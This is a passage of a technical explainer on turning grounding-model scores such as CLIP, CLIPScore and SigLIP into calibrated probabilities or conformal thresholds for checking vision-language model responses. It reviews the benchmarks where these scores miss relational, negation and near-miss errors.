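# Using grounding-model scores to judge whether a generated response is correct

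## What a grounding score is and how it can be turned into a probability

A grounding model scores how well a piece of text fits an image, a sound or some other input. Engineers built most of these models for other tasks, such as finding photographs that match a description or drawing boxes around objects, but the same scores can help check what another model has written. This text usually comes from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text in reply. Such a model can write a fluent sentence that the image does not support.

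Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use "hallucination" to mean output that is false or has no basis in the material supplied to the model. Some detection methods examine only the model that wrote the answer, for instance by measuring how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. Others compare the answer with an outside source, such as a search engine or a second model. A grounding model is one of these outside checks, and the grounding score is the unadjusted number it returns for a text and an input.

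*Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding* (Padhi, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of why an outside check can help. Given an MRI scan of a brain, the medical vision-language model LLaVA-Med named the lung and the spinal cord, and it stayed wrong when the researchers sampled more answers. They then gave the scan to BiomedParse, a model that marks the part of a medical image named in a text. BiomedParse could not locate a lung, and it labelled the whole image as lung with a confidence of zero. On a chest X-ray, it put a box around the lung with a confidence of 100%. The researchers checked 75 test cases by hand and found consistently wrong answers like LLaVA-Med's in 25 of them, so agreement among repeated answers would have been a poor guide for a third of that small sample.

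Deciding whether to accept a response is easy when its score is 0 or 1. Most scores lie in between, and many are not meaningfully on a scale from 0 to 1. If a grounding model returns 0.25 for an image and a response, a user still needs to know how often responses with that score are correct, or at least whether to accept this one.

The word "correct" also needs a definition. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the target that a score should track, the criterion that decides whether an output meets the target, and the metric that compares the two. They point out that published work labels outputs by different criteria, such as exact match with a reference answer or sameness of meaning, and then compares the results as if the labels were alike. A response can also fit an image without answering the question. "This is a scan of a head" fits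 the brain MRI but doesn't answer a question about a tumour. A grounding score measures fit to the image, so it is only evidence that a response is correct.

### Similarity models, detectors and second vision-language models

Padhi and colleagues sort grounding models into three groups by what the model returns. A similarity model returns one number for the whole image and the whole text. The best-known example, CLIP, turns the image and the text into one vector each and measures their similarity as the cosine of the angle between them. CLIPScore, a common measure for captions, is 2.5 times this cosine, with negative values set to zero. BiomedCLIP does the same as CLIP for medical images. A similarity model accepts any short sentence and runs quickly, but its single number doesn't show which word is wrong.

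An open-vocabulary detector searches an image for whatever a text names and returns boxes with scores, while a segmenter marks the exact region. GroundedSAM, which Padhi and colleagues used on everyday photographs, combines the two. Its detector, Grounding DINO, finds a box for the text, and a segmentation model then outlines the object inside it. Models like this suit responses that name visible objects, but it is less obvious what they should search for when the response is "no" or "about to rain". Detector scores also have their own biases.

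The remaining option is a second vision-language model, which receives the image and the response and judges whether the response is right. Padhi and colleagues used Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2-VL in this role. One way to get a number out of such a model is to read off the probabilities it gives to the words "yes" and "no" and to compute

$$s = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

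This number lies between 0 and 1, but that is not enough to make it a probability. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, computed the same ratio with "true" and "false" for a language model that judged its own answers to 1,500 factual questions. The ratio indicated near-certainty whether the answer was right or wrong. Their test involved no images and no second model, but it gives a reason to check any model's yes-or-no score before treating it as a probability.

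### How CLIP learns to rank pairs

The way CLIP is trained explains why its similarity scores are not probabilities. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Each training batch contains $N$ = 32,768 of these pairs. An image encoder turns each image into a vector $x_i$, and a text encoder turns each text into a vector $y_j$. All vectors are scaled to length 1, so the product $x_i \cdot y_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them. A batch therefore yields $N \times N$ cosines, $N$ from real pairs and $N^2 - N$ from mismatched ones.

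For each image, the training procedure converts its row of cosines into shares that add up to 1 (the softmax function):

$$P(\text{text } i \mid \text{image } i) = \frac{e^{\,t\, x_i \cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,t\, x_i \cdot y_j}}$$

The scaling factor $t$ starts at about 14, is capped at 100, and is learned along with CLIP's other parameters. The procedure repeats this calculation for each text over all images. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the real pairs' shares, so it falls when real pairs score above the mismatched pairs in the same batch.

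Adding the same constant $c$ to every cosine in the batch does not change the loss, because it multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by $e^{tc}$, which cancels. A model that scores real pairs at 0.3 and mismatched pairs at 0.1 therefore has the same loss as one that scores them at 0.7 and 0.5. Training determines the differences between cosines but not their overall level, so a cosine of 0.25 does not mean a 25% probability.

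The softmax shares are probabilities of which text on a given list came with the image, not of whether a text is correct. In an invented example with $t$ = 100, "a dog on a sofa" has a cosine of 0.28 and "a cat on a sofa" has 0.23. The first text gets a share of 0.99, because the gap of 0.05 becomes a factor of $e^5$, about 148. Adding "a puppy on a couch", also at 0.28, lowers the first text's share to 0.50, although neither that text nor the image has changed. The shares would still add up to 1 if the image showed a horse in a field and every text on the list were false. Someone checking one response usually has no such list, and no assurance that any text on it would be true.

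A subtler problem is that almost all the mismatched texts in a training batch describe an unrelated picture, whereas a vision-language model's wrong responses tend to be close to the truth. For example, a response might describe the right kitchen but give the wrong number of chairs. A grounding model that ranks matching texts above unrelated ones may not rank correct responses above nearly correct ones.

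### SigLIP and the mix of pairs

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, changed the training task. Their model, SigLIP, treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no case: did this text come with this image? The output for one pair is

$$P(\text{match}) = \sigma(t\, x \cdot y + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $b$ is a learned offset. Raising all the cosines by a constant now changes the loss unless $b$ moves to make up for it. The output has an absolute level, and one can properly read it as a probability.

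However, it is a probability for the pairs that SigLIP saw in training, and almost all of those were mismatched. A batch of 16,384 matching pairs (16k in the paper) also yields about 268 million mismatched combinations, so a random combination is a match about once in 16,000 times. Zhai and colleagues therefore started the offset $b$ at −10, which gives a pair with a cosine of zero a probability of $\sigma(-10)$, or about 1 in 22,000. When they started it at 0, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, fell from 63.0% to 61.7%.

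They also varied the ratio of mismatched to matched pairs in training, lowering it from 16,000 to 1.6 by leaving mismatched pairs out of the loss. As the ratio fell, the learned offset rose, and so did the scores overall. A probability that depends on how common matches are should behave this way.

SigLIP's probabilities depend heavily on how rare matches are in its training batches. A probability of 0.001, for example, is 16 times the rate at which matches occur in those batches, so it is evidence for a match. If matches and mismatches were equally common, and the scores within each group stayed the same, the probability for that pair would be about 0.94. Even that figure is too high for judging responses, where the mismatches are near misses and not random captions. For image classification, *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that users of SigLIP typically replace the sigmoid with a softmax over all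 candidate categories, which makes each probability depend again on the list of candidates.

So a user who wants the probability that a response is correct has to get it from examples of the task itself. We first define what would count as success, then describe the methods.

### Measuring a confidence

Write $\hat p$ for the confidence that some method assigns to a response, and let $y$ be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. The confidence is calibrated if, among responses with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct:

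$$P(y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

If a method is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 responses with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the standard tools for checking this popular in machine learning. One of them, the reliability diagram, sorts responses into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points from a calibrated method lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many responses each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on very few responses.

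The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. With $n$ responses in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For example, suppose 60 responses have an average confidence of 0.9 and 45 of them (75%) are correct, while another 40 have an average confidence of 0.4 and 16 of them (40%) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

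The choice of bins affects the result, sometimes greatly. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that the binned error can never exceed the true error, and gives an example where it is far smaller. In the example, the confidence is always very close to 0.5 but differs slightly for each input, and the inputs with a label of 1 are exactly those in the middle half of the range. The accuracy at any single confidence value is therefore either 0 or 1, and the true error is 0.5. But if the range is split into two bins at 0.5, each bin has an accuracy of one half, so the binned error is nearly zero. A low ECE computed with a few wide bins is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration than it appears.

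The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and in expectation only the true probabilities reach the minimum. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

ECE and the Brier score need a confidence between 0 and 1, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs only scores that rank the responses. It is the chance that a random correct response scores above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often one would win a bet that the correct prediction in such a pair has the higher confidence. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Stretching or shifting the scores doesn't change their order, so one can compute AUROC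 directly on raw CLIP similarities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chose AUROC because the confidence signals it compared were not on a reliable probability scale.

### Why a low calibration error is not enough

A method can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. For example, if 70% of the responses in a set are correct, a method could ignore the image and the response and always return this base rate, 0.7. All responses would then fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE would be zero. Every comparison between a correct and an incorrect response would be a tie, so the AUROC would be 0.5.

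It is well known that predicting the overall accuracy for every response can push ECE towards zero. Matta and colleagues prove this for a close relative of ECE and count it among their reasons for rejecting calibration as the sole test of a confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also concede the point in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, although they want every benchmark to report calibration. The Brier score does penalise such a constant prediction, but less than one might hope. A constant equal to the base rate $\pi$ has a Brier score of $\pi(1 - \pi)$, which is 0.25 when half the responses are correct but only 0.09 when 90% are. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

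Every method in the next part of this section uses labelled examples to fit a conversion from grounding scores to probabilities. If the grounding score carries no information about correctness, the best-fitting conversion gives every response the same probability, which is the base rate of correct responses in those examples. ECE then falls sharply after calibration, but it would fall just as much if random numbers replaced the grounding scores. Only AUROC, or a comparison of the Brier score with that of always predicting the base rate, can rule out an uninformative grounding score.

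*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite failure in language models whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well despite a high ECE. This failure is easier to fix, because converting scores to probabilities can correct a distorted scale but can't make up for scores that rank answers poorly.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects AUROC values from the literature on factual question answering and finds that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71, reducing a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also means withholding 52% of the correct ones. That share falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95. These figures are for language models judging text, and the exact share depends on the shape of the score distributions, but the same arithmetic applies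 to grounding scores. A grounding score with an AUROC of 0.75 would be useful for ordering responses for human review, but as an automatic filter it would withhold many correct responses.

### Fitting the conversion

Converting a grounding score into a probability requires a calibration set of responses that each have a grounding score and a label, correct or incorrect, and that are not used in the final test. The three common methods differ mainly in how flexible the curve from score to probability can be.

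Platt scaling, or logistic scaling, uses an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$\hat q = \sigma(a s + b)$$

A standard fitting procedure finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most probable. It does not change the grounding model. If $a$ is positive, a higher score always gives a higher probability, so the responses stay in the same order and AUROC does not change.

Isotonic regression drops the S shape and requires only that the curve never falls:

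$$\min_f \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(f(s_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(s) \le f(s') \text{ whenever } s \le s'$$

The solution is a step function. It can fit an irregular relation between score and accuracy that Platt scaling would miss, but it needs more examples, and it assigns the same probability to all responses whose scores fall on the same step.

Temperature scaling has a single parameter $T$. It applies to a model that returns a list of raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per candidate answer:

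$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j / T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the shares and lowers the confidence, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them, but neither changes the top answer. Guo and colleagues found this method, the simplest, to be the most effective on image classifiers. For one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reached 5.0%. This ranking needs to be checked before it is applied to grounding scores. A single CLIP similarity comes with no list of alternatives, and $\sigma(s/T)$ is above 0.5 for every positive $s$ at any positive $T$. The offset $b$ in Platt scaling allows a cosine of 0.25 to map to a probability below 0.5. Papers use the names of these methods loosely. For example, Angelopoulos and colleagues present a two-parameter logistic fit as temperature scaling.

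These curves have a guarantee of low ECE only in a restricted case. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if one fixes $K$ bins in advance and assigns each bin the accuracy of the calibration examples in it, the expected ECE is at most $\sqrt{K/2n}$ for any distribution of the data, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples. With 10 bins and 1,000 examples, the bound is 0.07. They also show that a conversion that maps distinct scores to distinct probabilities, as Platt scaling does, cannot have a comparable guarantee when scores vary continuously. People still use Platt scaling because its two parameters are easy to fit on a few hundred examples, but its calibration should be tested rather than assumed.

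An invented example will make this concrete. Suppose that half the responses in a calibration set are correct, and that Platt scaling on their CLIP similarities gives

$$p = \sigma(40 s - 11).$$

A similarity of 0.25 gives a probability of $\sigma(-1)$ = 0.27, and a similarity of 0.30 gives $\sigma(1)$ = 0.73. The probability is 0.5 at a similarity of 0.275. An increase of only 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, can therefore move a response from probably wrong to probably right.

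This curve would be exactly right if the scores followed bell-shaped distributions, centred on 0.30 for correct responses and 0.25 for incorrect ones, both with a standard deviation of 0.035. It would then have an ECE of zero, an AUROC of 0.84 and a Brier score of 0.16. A constant confidence of 0.5 would also have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its Brier score 0.25.

### When the base rate changes

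Guo and colleagues state that all these methods assume the calibration data and the later data come from the same distribution. This assumption can fail in ordinary use of grounding scores, such as when a developer fits a conversion on the responses of one vision-language model and then replaces that model with a better one. Fewer responses are then wrong, so the base rate of correct responses rises.

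The simplest version of this change keeps the grounding scores of correct responses distributed as before, and likewise those of incorrect responses, so that only their proportions differ. Bayes' rule then gives the correction. Write $f_1(s)$ and $f_0(s)$ for how common the score $s$ is among correct and among incorrect responses, and $\pi$ for the base rate. The log-odds that a response with score $s$ is correct are

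$$\log \frac{P(y = 1 \mid s)}{P(y = 0 \mid s)} = \log \frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} + \log \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}.$$

The first term depends on the grounding model and on the kinds of right and wrong responses it meets. The second depends only on the base rate. In the invented example the base rate was 50%, the second term was zero, and $40s - 11$ was the first term by itself. If the base rate moves to 80%, the odds before looking at the score go from 1 to 4, and the log-odds of every response rise by log 4, or 1.39:

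| CLIP similarity | Base rate 20% | Base rate 50% | Base rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

A response with a score of 0.25 is probably wrong if the base rate of correct responses is 50%, but probably right if it is 80%. A developer who kept the old curve would understate the chance of correctness for every response, and the ECE would rise from zero to roughly 0.2. AUROC depends only on the scores within each group, so it would stay at 0.84, and a developer who monitored only AUROC would miss the problem.

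Correcting the curve here only requires estimating the new base rate from a modest sample of labelled responses and adjusting the offset $b$. If the better model also makes subtler mistakes, its wrong responses will score closer to its right ones. This changes $f_0$, which adjusting the offset cannot correct. The base rate and $f_0$ probably often change together, because the errors that a stronger model stops making are presumably the blatant ones. In that case, it is safer to collect new labels and refit the curve.

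### Thresholds with a stated error rate

Many applications do not need a probability. They need a rule for accepting or rejecting a response, and some assurance about how often the rule goes wrong. Conformal methods choose a threshold on a calibration set so that a stated error rate holds on new data of the same kind. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common form, split conformal prediction. For a question with several candidate answers it works as follows:

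1. Choose a measure of how badly a text fits an image. With a grounding score $s$, the negative score $-s$ will do.
2. Compute this measure for $n$ calibration images, each with its correct answer.
3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, sort the $n$ values from lowest to highest, and take the value at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is the threshold.
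4. For a new image, keep every candidate answer whose value does not exceed the threshold.

The answers kept for the new image then include the correct one with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. With 99 calibration images and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th value. This error rate requires at least 9 calibration images, because with fewer, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list.

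The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that any reordering of the examples has the same joint distribution (*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, 2023). If the new example is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument holds regardless of the grounding model's quality.

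Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee holds even with random scores, because the method then keeps a large enough random selection of answers. The output is useless, as with the constant confidence. *Robust Validation* (2020) stresses that even with good scores, coverage can fail as soon as the distribution of inputs changes, and that the guarantee is an average over inputs. A threshold with 90% coverage overall might keep 97% of the correct answers about animals but only 60% of those about printed text. Exchangeability can also fail in a less obvious way. Ten statements from one caption share an image and tend to be right or wrong together, so a thousand statements from a hundred captions are not a thousand independent examples.

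The rule accepts a response if its value is within the threshold. In the invented example, a large calibration set of correct responses and an $\alpha$ of 0.1 put the threshold at a similarity of about 0.255. The rule then accepts 90% of correct responses, as guaranteed, but also 45% of incorrect ones, which the guarantee doesn't cover. A developer who is more concerned about accepting errors can calibrate on incorrect responses instead. This raises the threshold to about 0.295, so that at most 10% of incorrect responses pass in expectation, but only 55% of correct ones do.

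Each of these thresholds remains valid when the base rate changes, provided the scores within each group stay the same, because calibration used only one group. But the share of accepted responses that are correct, which is often what users care about, does change. With the threshold at 0.255, that share is 67% when half of all responses are correct, 89% when the base rate is 80%, and 33% when it is 20%. A threshold can therefore keep 90% of correct responses even though most of the responses it accepts are wrong. Bounding the errors among accepted responses requires a method that controls that quantity directly, on calibration data with the right base rate.

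## CLIPScore and the caption errors it misses

Researchers used to judge an image caption mainly by comparing it with captions that people had written for the same image. CIDEr, one of the standard measures, counts the phrases that a caption shares with these references and gives rare phrases more weight. References are expensive to collect, and a correct caption can score badly because it uses other words. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, did without references and compared the caption with the image itself:

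$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

Here $c$ and $v$ are CLIP's vectors for the caption and the image. Hessel and colleagues put "A photo depicts" before every caption, which improved the results slightly.

The factor of 2.5 makes the numbers easier to read. With ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP Hessel and colleagues used, cosines ran from about 0 to about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads them from about 0 to 1. This doesn't change the order of the captions, and a score can still exceed 1. A CLIPScore of 0.75 corresponds to a cosine of 0.30 and is not a probability. They add that the factor suits only ViT-B/32, because other versions of CLIP may produce cosines in a different range. For the same reason, a threshold chosen for one version may be badly wrong for another.

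### Agreement with human ratings

Hessel and colleagues mostly tested whether CLIPScore ranks captions as people do. In the Flickr8K-Expert data, experts graded 5,664 image-caption pairs from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (no errors). The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs of captions that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. CLIPScore reached 51.2, where 100 is perfect agreement. If there were no ties, that would mean the same order for about 76% of pairs. The best earlier measure, which used references, reached 50.1, and CIDEr reached 43.9. CLIPScore also scored higher on Composite, a set of 12,000 ratings (53.8 against 52.4), and on 145,000 yes-or-no judgements from crowd workers (34.4 against 29.5).

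In another data set, Pascal-50S, people chose the better of two captions. When people wrote both captions and one was wrong, CLIPScore matched the majority's choice 99.3% of the time. This fell to 70.4% when two captioning models described the same image, which is closer to judging generated responses. To check that CLIP had not memorised the test images, Hessel and colleagues also tried 250 of their own unpublished photos. CLIPScore matched the majority's choice in 86% of cases, compared with 93% agreement among the human raters.

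CLIPScore did much worse on news photographs, where it matched human preferences 65% of the time, compared with 93% for a measure that used reference captions. News captions often contain facts that aren't visible in the photograph. For a photograph of a room, CLIPScore favoured a caption about a magazine's dining room, while people preferred one that mentioned the Junior League of New York, whose house tour was the reason for the picture.

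Newer measures agree somewhat better with human ratings. In *BEiTScore*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) trained a model that reads the image and the caption together. It scored 60.2 on Flickr8K-Expert, compared with the 52.3 they measured for CLIPScore. Leaving out the training stage that uses captions with deliberately inserted errors hardly changed the model's agreement with human ratings, and both versions scored 59.5 on Composite. They take this as a sign that the rating sets mostly reflect the overall fit of short captions. If so, a high correlation with human ratings is weak evidence that a measure detects the small errors typical of vision-language models.

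### One wrong noun

The FOIL dataset tests whether a model can detect caption errors. It pairs human captions with copies in which one noun phrase has been replaced by a similar but wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". Hessel and colleagues compared the CLIPScores of a true and a false caption for each of 32,000 images, and the true caption scored higher in 87.2% of cases. An earlier estimate of human agreement, for people who saw one caption at a time, was about 92%.

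Someone who has to judge a single response can't make this comparison, and judging one caption by a fixed threshold is harder. To see why, write the score of a caption as

$$s = u + d\,y + e.$$

Here $u$ is how high captions of this image tend to score in general, $y$ is 1 for a correct caption and 0 for a wrong one, $d$ is the average gain from being correct, and $e$ is whatever variation is left. When two captions describe the same image, $u$ is the same for both and cancels. Across different images it doesn't. If $u$ and $e$ follow bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_e$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

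$$\text{accuracy on pairs} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_e}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC across images} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_u^2)}}\right).$$

An accuracy of 87.2% on pairs corresponds to $\Phi(1.14)$. If differences between images contribute three times as much variance as $e$, the 1.14 halves and the AUROC is only $\Phi(0.57)$, or 0.72. If half the captions are wrong, the best fixed threshold classifies 66% of all captions correctly.

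The factor of three is invented, but a real test on single captions also gave a modest result. Nam, Im and colleagues (*Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, 2024) ranked individual FOIL captions, half of them wrong, by CLIPScore and measured average precision. A random order would give about 0.5 and a perfect order 1. CLIPScore reached 0.707 with ViT-B/32 and 0.763 with a much larger version of CLIP.

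FOIL's errors are also artificial. Nam and colleagues ran the same test on HAT, a set of 400 captions in which people had marked errors made by captioning models. About 34% of these captions contain an error, so ranking them at random would give an average precision of about 0.34. CLIPScore reached 0.385, barely better than chance, though the set is small.

### Captions that share most of their words

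Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested real model errors on a much larger scale. They took questions about photographs from VQAv2, a standard data set, and collected answers from ALBEF, a vision-language model. A language model then turned each question and answer into a statement, such as "The color of the grass is brown." A wrong answer produces a statement that differs from the correct one in only a word or two.

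CLIPScore failed to rank the correct statement above the incorrect one for 46.3% of the 38,383 questions that ALBEF had got wrong. Guessing would fail in 50% of cases, and people failed in 15.4% of the 2,000 cases they saw. An expert who checked 100 of the "wrong" answers accepted 10 as right, but this can't explain much of CLIPScore's failure rate. Even if 10% of all the "wrong" answers were right and CLIPScore did no better than guessing on those, it would still have failed on about 46% of the rest.

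How well the scores separated correct answers from wrong ones depended heavily on the kind of question. Ahmadi and Agrawal rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. For questions that began "what animal", statements with correct answers averaged 0.544 and those with wrong answers 0.436. Wrong answers scored higher than correct ones for "how many" (0.475 and 0.468) and "what time" (0.469 and 0.405). Across all 179,297 answers, the averages for correct and wrong answers were practically the same (0.480 and 0.481).

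CLIPScore seems to reward captions for naming things that are in the picture, whether or not the sentence makes sense. In one example, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736, while the true statement scored 0.405. The pattern held on average over 23,841 questions about colours, times, numbers and brands. Answers that named a visible object averaged 0.526, true answers 0.501 and plausible wrong answers 0.474.

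Even among true captions, the score depends on what the caption mentions. Captions that listed three objects in the image averaged 0.561, while captions that listed one averaged 0.449. Captions that mentioned large objects also scored higher than those that mentioned small ones. A brief, correct answer about a small object therefore tends to score lower than an equally correct answer that lists several large ones.

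### Word order, relations and negation

If the score depends mostly on which things a caption names, an edit that keeps those things but changes the meaning should barely affect it. Researchers have built several benchmarks around such edits, including ARO (attribution, relation and order), which contains more than 50,000 cases. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) cites a case in which BLIP, a model similar in purpose to CLIP, preferred "the grass is eating the horse" to the correct caption with 81% confidence.

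ARO has a weakness of its own. One of its pairs, quoted in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026), sets "a crouching cat and an open door" against "an open cat and a crouching door". A language model could reject the second caption without seeing the image. The makers of SugarCrepe therefore had a language model write fluent wrong captions, so that text alone would no longer give the answer away. SugarCrepe has 7,511 trials, as *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) describes, each with one image and two captions. Nam and colleagues report how often CLIPScore picked the right one, using the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP:

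| Edit that made the caption wrong | Object | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by another | 94% | 79% | 65% |
| Swapped within the caption | 60% | 62% | – |
| Added | 78% | 72% | – |

Guessing would give 50%. CLIPScore detects a replaced object almost every time, but it often misses a replaced relation or a swap. *BindCLIP* (2026) explains that these edits leave the content words almost or exactly unchanged, and that a similarity between two summary vectors mainly reflects which words are present. Comparing each word with each region of the image does not solve this by itself. In "a red tin and a blue bottle", the word "red" would match a red region whether that region was part of the tin or the bottle.

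Models that write text now score much higher on SugarCrepe. *COCO-Tree* (2025) tested seven of them and describes their performance as "already extremely high". The scores may overstate their ability, since *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) calls the benchmark "hackable" and describes its successor, SugarCrepe++, as more reliable.

Winoground is harder because it changes the image as well. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), it has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. Its strictest measure, the group score, counts an example as solved only if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones. Four random scores would meet this condition in 4 of their 24 possible orders, or one time in six. When Winoground appeared in 2022, every model in its original evaluation scored close to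 chance. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning* reports that a method that adds an analysis of the caption's grammar reached a group score of 66.0, the best for an open-source system as of March 2026.

Progress on Winoground does not necessarily carry over to CLIP-like models. Delisle and Perona (2026) note in *CompoSET* that the two images in such tests usually show different scenes, so a model can match them to captions without detecting the detail in question. They generated 80 realistic scenes and edited one thing at a time, such as a colour, a count or a position, to produce 1,776 pairs. The images in a pair differ in 8% of their pixels on average, compared with 97% in earlier benchmarks. All 22 dual encoders they tested, which like CLIP turn the image and the text into separate vectors, performed at or below chance.

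A bias toward certain wordings can push a model's results below chance. Suppose a model always scores "a blue tin" higher than "a red tin", whichever image it is given. It will always get one of the two images wrong and so never solve the pair, whereas random scores would sometimes solve it.

CLIP's trouble with negation is a particular problem for judging responses, because "no" is such a common answer. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, which includes questions with four possible descriptions of an image. On ordinary photographs, the best CLIP model chose correctly 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On one set of images, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description described what was present, but only 3% of the time when it described what was absent. Larger models and SigLIP did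 no better. A shortage of training examples may be part of the cause, since *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that negation occurs in at most 0.7% of training captions.

More recent CLIP variants have improved only a little. *HANCLIP* (2026) raised the average accuracy of one variant from 35% to 41% and of another from 28% to 39%. Models that write text are far better at the same kind of question. *Explicit Logic Channel for Validation and Enhancement of MLLMs on Zero-Shot Tasks* (2026) measured 93% accuracy for InternVL3-8B and 62% for the older LLaVA-1.5-13B. A developer who used CLIP to check InternVL3's negative statements would be relying on a model that handles negation less accurately than InternVL3 does.

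### Plain words and a single threshold

Nam and colleagues found another problem in captions that CLIPScore and their own measure ranked very differently. Many captions that matched the image perfectly but used mostly common words, such as "man", "car" and "woman", had low CLIPScores. Others scored high because they contained a specific matching term, such as "zebra" or "superman", even when they also had a blatant error, such as "cookie" in place of "child".

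These are impressions from selected examples, and picking the most extreme disagreements between two measures probably exaggerates the pattern. But Ahmadi and Agrawal also found, by comparing true captions, that a correct caption's score depends heavily on what it mentions.

This matters a great deal when a single threshold is applied to all captions. Suppose half of all captions use plain words and half use specific ones, and half of each kind are correct. Plain captions average a cosine of 0.27 when correct and 0.22 when wrong, while specific captions average 0.33 and 0.28. The standard deviation within each of the four groups is 0.018. Across both kinds, correct captions average 0.30 and wrong ones 0.25, each with a standard deviation of 0.035, as in the invented example of the previous section.

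A cosine threshold of 0.275 would reject 61% of the correct plain captions and accept 61% of the wrong specific ones. No single threshold classifies more than 72% of all captions correctly, although separate thresholds of 0.245 for plain captions and 0.305 for specific ones would get 92% right. Converting the scores to probabilities does not help. Half of all captions with a cosine of 0.275 are correct, so a curve calibrated on all captions returns 50% at that score. But a plain caption with that score is correct 99% of the time, and a specific one 1% of the time.

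Real captions don't fall into such clear groups, but a developer could check for this problem by sorting a calibration set by how common the captions' words are, then comparing accuracy between captions with common words and captions with rarer words that received the same score.

Nam and colleagues' own measure uses CLIP to score individual words. It estimates from CLIP's internal gradients whether attention to each word raises or lowers the similarity with the image. Words with a clearly negative value count as errors. On FOIL, the word with the lowest value was the replaced noun 73% of the time with ViT-B/32 and 84% with the larger version. They also combine the negative values with the overall cosine to get F-CLIPScore, which raised average precision on FOIL from 0.763 to 0.806 with the larger CLIP.

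On SugarCrepe, F-CLIPScore was right 89% of the time about added objects, compared with 78% for CLIPScore, but it was worse on every type of replacement and swap. On the real errors in HAT, its average precision was 0.36, slightly below CLIPScore's. F-CLIPScore can locate a wrong noun, but like CLIP, it has trouble with relations.

### Errors that both models make

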